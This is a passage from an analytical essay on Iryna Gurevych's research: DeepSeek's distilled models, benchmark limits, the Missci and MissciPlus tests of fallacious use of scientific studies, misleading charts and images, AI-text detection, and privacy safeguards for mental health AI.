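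DeepSeek's own results show the difference. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, R1 scored 79.8%. The distilled models ranged from 28.9%, for the one with 1.5 billion parameters, to 72.6%, for one with 32 billion. "Comparable" fairly describes the best of them, at least in mathematics, but not the smallest. DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which reached only 47%. Imitation is a different method from reinforcement learning, though these results show that it can work better for a model of that size.

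The test therefore provides little evidence about R1 itself. R1 is almost ten times the size of the largest distilled model, was built on a different base model and was trained differently. It may well have done better on the plain questions, but finding out would require testing it. The lab's publicity obscured the difference between R1 and the distilled models. Both TU Darmstadt's *Putting Deepseek Models to the Test* (2025) and a post that Gurevych (2025) shared on Bluesky describe the article as an examination of R1 and R1-Zero, without mentioning distillation.

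The experiment examined training on worked answers, which closely resembles instruction tuning. Gurevych and Bigoulaeva noted that a variant of instruction tuning was only one part of DeepSeek's procedure. For the distilled models, it was essentially the whole procedure. The results therefore suggest that imitating good answers, with or without long chains of reasoning, does not reliably teach a model to handle unfamiliar wording. This agrees with the group's earlier findings on instruction tuning and leaves open whether reinforcement learning does any better.

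*Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), a later study, found that distillation does help somewhat with basic language understanding. It compares ordinary models with their DeepSeek-distilled versions on six datasets, which mostly test whether a model can identify whom a pronoun refers to. Scores rose by 31% in relative terms, which would take a model from 40% to about 52%. The study attributes part of the gain to better instruction-following. Even so, the distilled models scored only just above random, so Gurevych and Bigoulaeva were probably right that these particular models do poorly on some easy language tasks.

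### The Frankfurter Allgemeine article

On 2 November 2025, the national daily Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung published a second article by Gurevych and Bigoulaeva, "Wie weit die Künstliche Intelligenz wirklich ist" ("How far artificial intelligence has really come"). The article is behind a paywall, but TU Darmstadt's public summary, *How Far Artificial Intelligence Has Really Come* (2025), lists its subjects: the rapid succession of new models, the growing importance of agents and tool use, the shift to training for reasoning, and the limits of what benchmark results reveal. The summary does not include any of the article's arguments.

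An agent is a system in which a model takes a series of actions towards a goal, usually with tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Tools can make up for some of a model's weaknesses. For example, a model that is bad at multiplication can call a calculator, but only if it recognises the problem as multiplication. Unfamiliar wording may prevent it from doing so.

The DeepSeek test illustrates why benchmark results can mislead, whether or not the newspaper article used it. Every model in the test would have appeared to understand "the more …, the more …" on a benchmark made up only of premise-and-hypothesis questions, but the same models would have looked much worse on the plain questions.

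### The evidence of 2026

AI models have since proved major open theorems. In December 2026, for example, Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* that an internal Anthropic model had constructed a counterexample that settled a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces.

Results like this count against the claim by Bigoulaeva and colleagues, in the January 2025 paper, that extrapolation from training data remains limited to extending existing patterns and does not enable "truly novel inference steps". They could reply that a proof recombines known techniques, but it is hard to see what the claim rules out if even solving a famous open problem only extends existing patterns. They also based the claim on fairly small models trained without reinforcement learning, so they had little evidence for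 a limit on what later systems could do.

Gurevych and Bigoulaeva wrote in the hoch³ article that an unfamiliar format causes trouble however hard or easy the task is. The theorems are consistent with this, because a model can still do excellent work on hard problems in a familiar format, and mathematical statements and proofs are plentiful in training data.

A better test of that article is whether models still fail at easy things. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that they still fail in seemingly simple scenarios. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark by Kelly and colleagues at Google, measures how consistently models correctly answer 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in 136 families of four. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on single tries, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and small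 variations of a question.

Part of that drop would occur even if the wording made no difference, because a model that gets each answer right 97% of the time, independently of the others, will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. The benchmark therefore supports the general idea that a model can solve one version of an easy question and fail the next, but it gives little reason to think that the best models of late 2026 would still fail a plain question about A and B.

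In September 2026, Nils Althaus interviewed Gurevych for a Frankfurter Allgemeine article on AI in research. According to the lab's summary in TU Darmstadt's *Press coverage* (2026), she argued that science will be "AI first" and that the challenge now is to make these systems verifiable and controllable. The summary does not mention question formats or reasoning models, so it does not show whether she still held her conclusion about DeepSeek. As summarized, her remarks suggest less confidence about control than her 2024 statement.

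## Her 2025 talks on misleading content and on AI in research

On 17 November 2025, Gurevych gave the Royal Society's Milner lecture, "How to spot and debunk misleading content". TU Darmstadt's *Milner Prize Lecture* (2025) announced it as a free event in London and online. The lecture comes with the Milner Award, which goes to one European computer scientist a year, according to MBZUAI (2025), the Abu Dhabi university where she is an adjunct professor. In 2024 she had called for more research on risks such as fake news, but this lecture was mostly about genuine material that leads people to a false conclusion.

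A blogger's summary, *How to Spot and Debunk Misleading Content* (2026), describes three of her examples. When OpenAI presented GPT-5, it showed a chart in which a bar labelled 52 was taller than one labelled 69. A viral post used a photograph of a huge crowd to suggest that Donald Trump could win New Jersey, but the crowd was at a concert in Rio de Janeiro. Another post claimed that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine worked against COVID-19 and attached a real, peer-reviewed study as proof.

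The blogger writes that such content is "intentionally framed" to mislead. Gurevych's own definition is broader, at least for charts. In her slides for *Facts n’ Fiction*, a similarly titled 2025 talk hosted by the Dutch research institute CWI, she calls a chart misleading if its design leads to wrong interpretations of the data, which would include charts that mislead by accident.

### What automated fact-checking leaves out

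An automated fact-checker usually takes a claim, searches a trusted source for evidence and predicts whether the evidence supports or contradicts the claim. Given "Sydney is the capital of Australia", it finds that the capital is Canberra and returns "false". This only works if someone has already published the contradicting fact. When people began to claim that hydroxychloroquine cured COVID-19, they could cite a study, but no contradicting evidence existed, so a system could return at most "not enough information".

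Gurevych takes three questions from a 2020 handbook on debunking by Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues: why people believed the claim, what makes it false, and why the alternative is correct. She argues that automated fact-checking concentrates on the second question and neglects the other two. This is a serious gap if the goal is to stop people from believing the claim, because someone who has seen a real study in a journal has a reason to believe it, and labeling the claim false does not address that reason.

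She therefore wants systems to examine the source a claim cites. The 2005 study behind the hydroxychloroquine claim tested a related drug, chloroquine, on the virus that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak. The researchers infected cells in a dish, added the drug immediately afterwards and looked for signs of the virus 16 to 18 hours later. The highest doses reduced infection by 90 to 94%. The claim therefore starts from a true finding, that chloroquine reduced infection with a coronavirus.

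To get from there to a cure for COVID-19, a reader has to assume that results in cells carry over to people. The hidden reasoning, according to the slides, is that the human body consists of cells. This is a fallacy of composition, which means inferring that what is true of the parts is true of the whole, such as that water isn't wet because hydrogen and oxygen aren't. The study didn't even use human cells, since its Vero E6 line comes from monkey kidneys.

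The reader also has to assume that the drug affects the 2003 virus and the COVID-19 virus in the same way because both are coronaviruses, which Gurevych classes as a false equivalence. *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) also mentions that the study tested chloroquine, while the claim is about hydroxychloroquine, a difference the slides leave out. Even if all these assumptions held, stopping a virus from spreading just after infection is different from curing someone who is already ill.

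Pointing out these steps shows that the study does not support the claim, but the claim could still be true. Researchers had to run clinical trials to find out, and in later large trials the drug did not help hospital patients. Gurevych's method is good for explaining why people believed a claim, but it can't replace counter-evidence or supply the correct alternative also recommended in the handbook.

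### Missci and its successor

Gurevych and three colleagues turned this analysis into *Missci*, a test for language models (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024). Annotators went through 527 articles by Health Feedback, a fact-checking organisation that works with scientists. They found 208 links to misrepresented studies, and from these they reconstructed 184 arguments containing 435 faulty steps. Most of the arguments concern COVID-19. For example, the claim that spike proteins produced by RNA vaccines can damage blood vessels cited a study whose conclusion was that vaccination could protect against such damage.

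The model receives the claim, the true statement it is based on and a detail of the study that undermines it, such as "the study used cell cultures". It has to write out the false assumption that connects them and choose the type of fallacy from a list of nine. GPT-4's first choice of type was right for 32% of the steps, compared with 22% for Meta's Llama 2 and 13% for random choice. GPT-4 got at least one step right in 57% of the arguments. When the researchers supplied the false assumption and asked only for its type, GPT-4 was right 77% of the time, so finding the unstated assumption seems to be the harder part.

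These scores probably understate how useful GPT-4's explanations were. In a manual check of 240 answers, the researchers judged up to 87% of its false assumptions to be necessary to the argument, though GPT-4 labeled only about half correctly. People disagree on this task too, with a single annotator finding on average 72.5% of the faulty steps in the final version.

Missci also made the task artificially easy. The researchers had paraphrased the study details from fact-checkers' articles, whose writers had already picked out the detail that mattered. The 2005 paper itself has a paragraph about Vero E6 cells, virus adsorption and immunofluorescence, and a reader has to realise that it describes an experiment in a dish. The successor, MissciPlus, therefore uses passages from the studies themselves for 114 of the arguments. Depending on the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo found at least one fallacy in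 58% to 62% of these arguments when it had the paraphrases, but in only 44% to 50% when it had the original passages. It was given these passages, whereas in practice it would have to search for them.

### How a genuine study misleads a model

Glockner and colleagues then asked four models whether the claims were true, with and without passages from the misused studies. For comparison, they did the same with 100 true health claims and relevant evidence. The table shows how often each model accepted a claim when asked directly for its verdict.

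| Model | False claims, no study | False claims, with misused study | True claims, no evidence | True claims, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4% | 27% | 50% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 39% | 47% | 78% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 8% | 44% | 69% | 80% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0% | 24% | 30% | 59% |

Every model accepted many more false claims when given the study. For all but Llama 2, the passages raised acceptance of false claims more than the evidence raised acceptance of true ones. Without the study, Llama 2 rejected all the false claims, but also 69% of the true ones. Specialised fact-checking models did no better. They were 82% to 91% accurate on the datasets they were trained for, but judged 37% to 56% of the false claims to be supported.

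Gurevych described the reverse problem in 2023, when she said that models rely on their parametric knowledge and neglect the prompt. Here the models mostly had the knowledge to reject the false claims, but the prompt overrode it. This also shows a limit to her 2023 proposal to let models retrieve information from reliable sources. The 2005 study is a reliable source, yet a model can retrieve it, quote it correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

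The models are now old, so we can infer little from these rates about the assistants of late 2026. But the test was easy in one way, because fact-checkers had publicly debunked all of these claims, probably in text that the models saw during training. For a new claim, a model would have no debunking from its training data to weigh against the study.

The results raise an obvious objection to Gurevych's programme, since a tool that explains fallacies would itself be an LLM. In a preliminary experiment, Glockner and colleagues found that their models detected fallacies in 85% to 99% of the false claims but also in 78% to 99% of the true ones. If 100 of 1,000 claims were false, a tool that flagged 90% of the false claims and 85% of the true ones would flag 855 claims, of which only 90 would be false. Part of the problem was that the researchers prompted the models to identify which fallacy applied,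 not whether there was one.

The group's Missci paper aims to keep the user in charge. Glockner and colleagues deliberately asked the models only to set out the discrepancies between claim and study, not to rate the claim as true or false. They recommend that whoever runs such a system have expertise in the subject, and they warn against using the tested models directly in the real world. This approach is sensible for professional fact-checkers, but it fits less well with the group's longer-term aim of a system for "passive consumers of social media", who are least likely to check an explanation. GPT-4 was good at writing plausible accounts of bad reasoning, and a plausible but spurious objection could turn readers against a sound study.

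### Photographs and charts

Gurevych's slides cite a finding that 80% of claims now involve more than text. Her example is a photograph that people shared as a picture of coronavirus victims in China. It showed an art project in Frankfurt, and Reuters had published it in March 2014. Checking only whether the caption is false misses most of what readers need to know, so her lab tries to recover where an image comes from, who took it, and when, where and why.

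The lab's system, COVE, searches the web and Wikipedia for this context and then judges the caption. On a widely used artificial dataset it was right 88% of the time, slightly less often than three competing systems. On 624 images from real fact-checking articles, each with one true and one false caption, it did best of the four but was right only 57% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and one competitor fell from 90% on the artificial data to 47%. Wrong Wikipedia entries accounted for 33% of COVE's errors, and misleading web pages for another 14%.

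The lab gave 18 models 143 questions about misleading charts and 124 about honest ones. According to *How to Spot and Debunk Misleading Content*, accuracy on the misleading charts fell below chance. Accuracy can fall this low because a misleading chart draws the viewer towards one particular wrong answer, while someone guessing would sometimes pick the right one. In one of Gurevych's slides, the answer to a question about gun deaths after 2005 is that they were decreasing. The chart appears to be a well-known one about Florida whose vertical axis runs downwards, so a rise looks like a fall.

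The two corrections that worked best were having the model convert the chart into a table and answer from that, and having it redraw the chart properly. A table of years and deaths, for example, has no axis that can be inverted. Both methods still require the model to read the values off the original chart correctly.

### Detecting machine-written text

Gurevych had commented on a different kind of detection in 2023. On 7 June, Science Media Center Germany, which supplies journalists with comments from experts, published statements on a model meant to expose AI-written texts. Its profile *Prof. Dr. Iryna Gurevych* lists her as a contributor, and the date comes from its profile of another contributor, *Prof. Dr. Martin Steinebach*. Neither profile includes her assessment or names the study. The model was probably a University of Kansas method that, according to Basic Thinking's *This tool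 should be able to recognise almost any AI text*, could very accurately tell ChatGPT's texts from those of human scientists.

Even a highly accurate detector can be a problem when universities or journals use it on a large scale. If it wrongly flags 1% of human texts, 100 of every 10,000 honest authors will face a false accusation. Detecting machine authorship would also do little against the misleading content Gurevych discussed in 2025, because people wrote the 2005 study and took the photograph in Rio, and an AI-written summary of either could be accurate.

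### AI as a colleague

At the Discovery Science conference in 2025, Gurevych spoke about AI in research. In her abstract for *Please meet AI, our dear new colleague*, she asks whether technology could even make scientists obsolete. The tasks she lists are assessing the impact of research, writing and revising manuscripts, judging their quality, peer review and scientific discussion, all of which concern scientists' papers rather than experiments or proofs. She argues that AI can effectively support specific steps like these, but that for complex tasks "expert-AI collaboration may be a more promising mode".

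The abstract does not reserve any task for people, so it leaves open what the expert contributes. Her own teaching gives one example. According to the science news service idw, instructors on the introductory course in scientific work that she runs with Thomas Arnold have used an AI assistant called LLMentor since the winter semester of 2025/26. It helps them assess students' research proposals and write feedback, because a large team of tutors finds it hard to mark consistently. A model can apply the same criteria hundreds of times. But if it takes citations at face value, as the models in the MissciPlus experiment often did, it will consistently miss a student's misuse of a source, and an instructor has to catch it.

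In the 2025 abstract, Gurevych presented collaboration with experts as what worked best. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems, which goes well beyond supporting a step in research, and her language also changed that year. In her "AI first" interview that September, according to TU Darmstadt's summary, she made control a condition for responsibility to stay with people.

She has also put some of the responsibility on users. TU Darmstadt's *Large language models are becoming our everyday companions* (2025) summarises an interview that the journal of the German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD) published on 5 May 2025, in which she explained why critical thinking is essential when working with generative models. The summary does not include her reasons. By the blogger's account, she ended the Milner lecture by encouraging people to stay curious, meet people from other cultures and question emotional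 framing. She also said that in conflict zones there may be no universal truth, only competing realities. That may hold for who is to blame for a war, but her own examples don't depend on it, since the crowd was in Rio whatever anyone believes about Trump.

### Privacy in mental health AI

*Towards Privacy-aware Mental Health AI Models* (Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych, 2025), a perspective article for Nature Computational Science, addresses the risk that patients' therapy recordings could leak. TU Darmstadt announced the article on 13 October in *AI with Confidentiality* (2025). The three researchers want AI to help therapists recognise conditions such as depression from a patient's words, voice and facial expressions. To train such a system, developers need recordings of real sessions, which contain names, life stories, voices and faces.

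Attackers can reconstruct speech from common acoustic features and faces from the positions of facial landmarks, so deleting the recordings and keeping only measurements is not enough to protect privacy. A trained model can also leak data. Gurevych had said in 2023 that people can sometimes get a model to reproduce its training text. Models are especially likely to memorise rare examples, and mental health datasets are small and contain many of them.

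The authors combine several safeguards, most of which make the data or the model less useful:

- **Removing personal details from transcripts.** Software can replace names, addresses and dates, but a patient may be identifiable from the story alone. Rewriting the whole text hides more, and may also erase the turns of phrase that a diagnosis depends on.
- **Disguising voices and faces.** Bleeping out names makes speech unnatural, and replacing a speaker's voice can make the voices in a dataset too alike. Some methods of altering faces preserve emotions, as a diagnosis requires, but leave age and gender recognisable.
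- **Generating synthetic patients.** ChatGPT has written artificial interviews about post-traumatic stress disorder that improved diagnosis when researchers added them to real ones. Synthetic video needs a great deal of computing power, and the existing methods were not designed for diagnosis.
- **Training with differential privacy.** Developers add random noise during training, so that the finished model depends very little on any one patient.

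Differential privacy is the only one of these with a mathematical guarantee. In its simplest form, it requires that for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one patient's record, and any set S of possible trained models, the training procedure M satisfies P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S). ε sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, including a patient can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely, so an attacker learns almost nothing about whether that patient took part. If ε is 3, including a patient can make an outcome up to about 20 times as likely.

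A smaller ε requires more noise, and Mandal and colleagues note that the standard method often performs poorly on language. The loss in performance is likely to be worst in their own field, because noise that would average out over millions of records can obscure the patterns in a few hundred. They give no general figure for the loss, and propose that developers measure each method's privacy and usefulness with both human evaluators and automatic tests.
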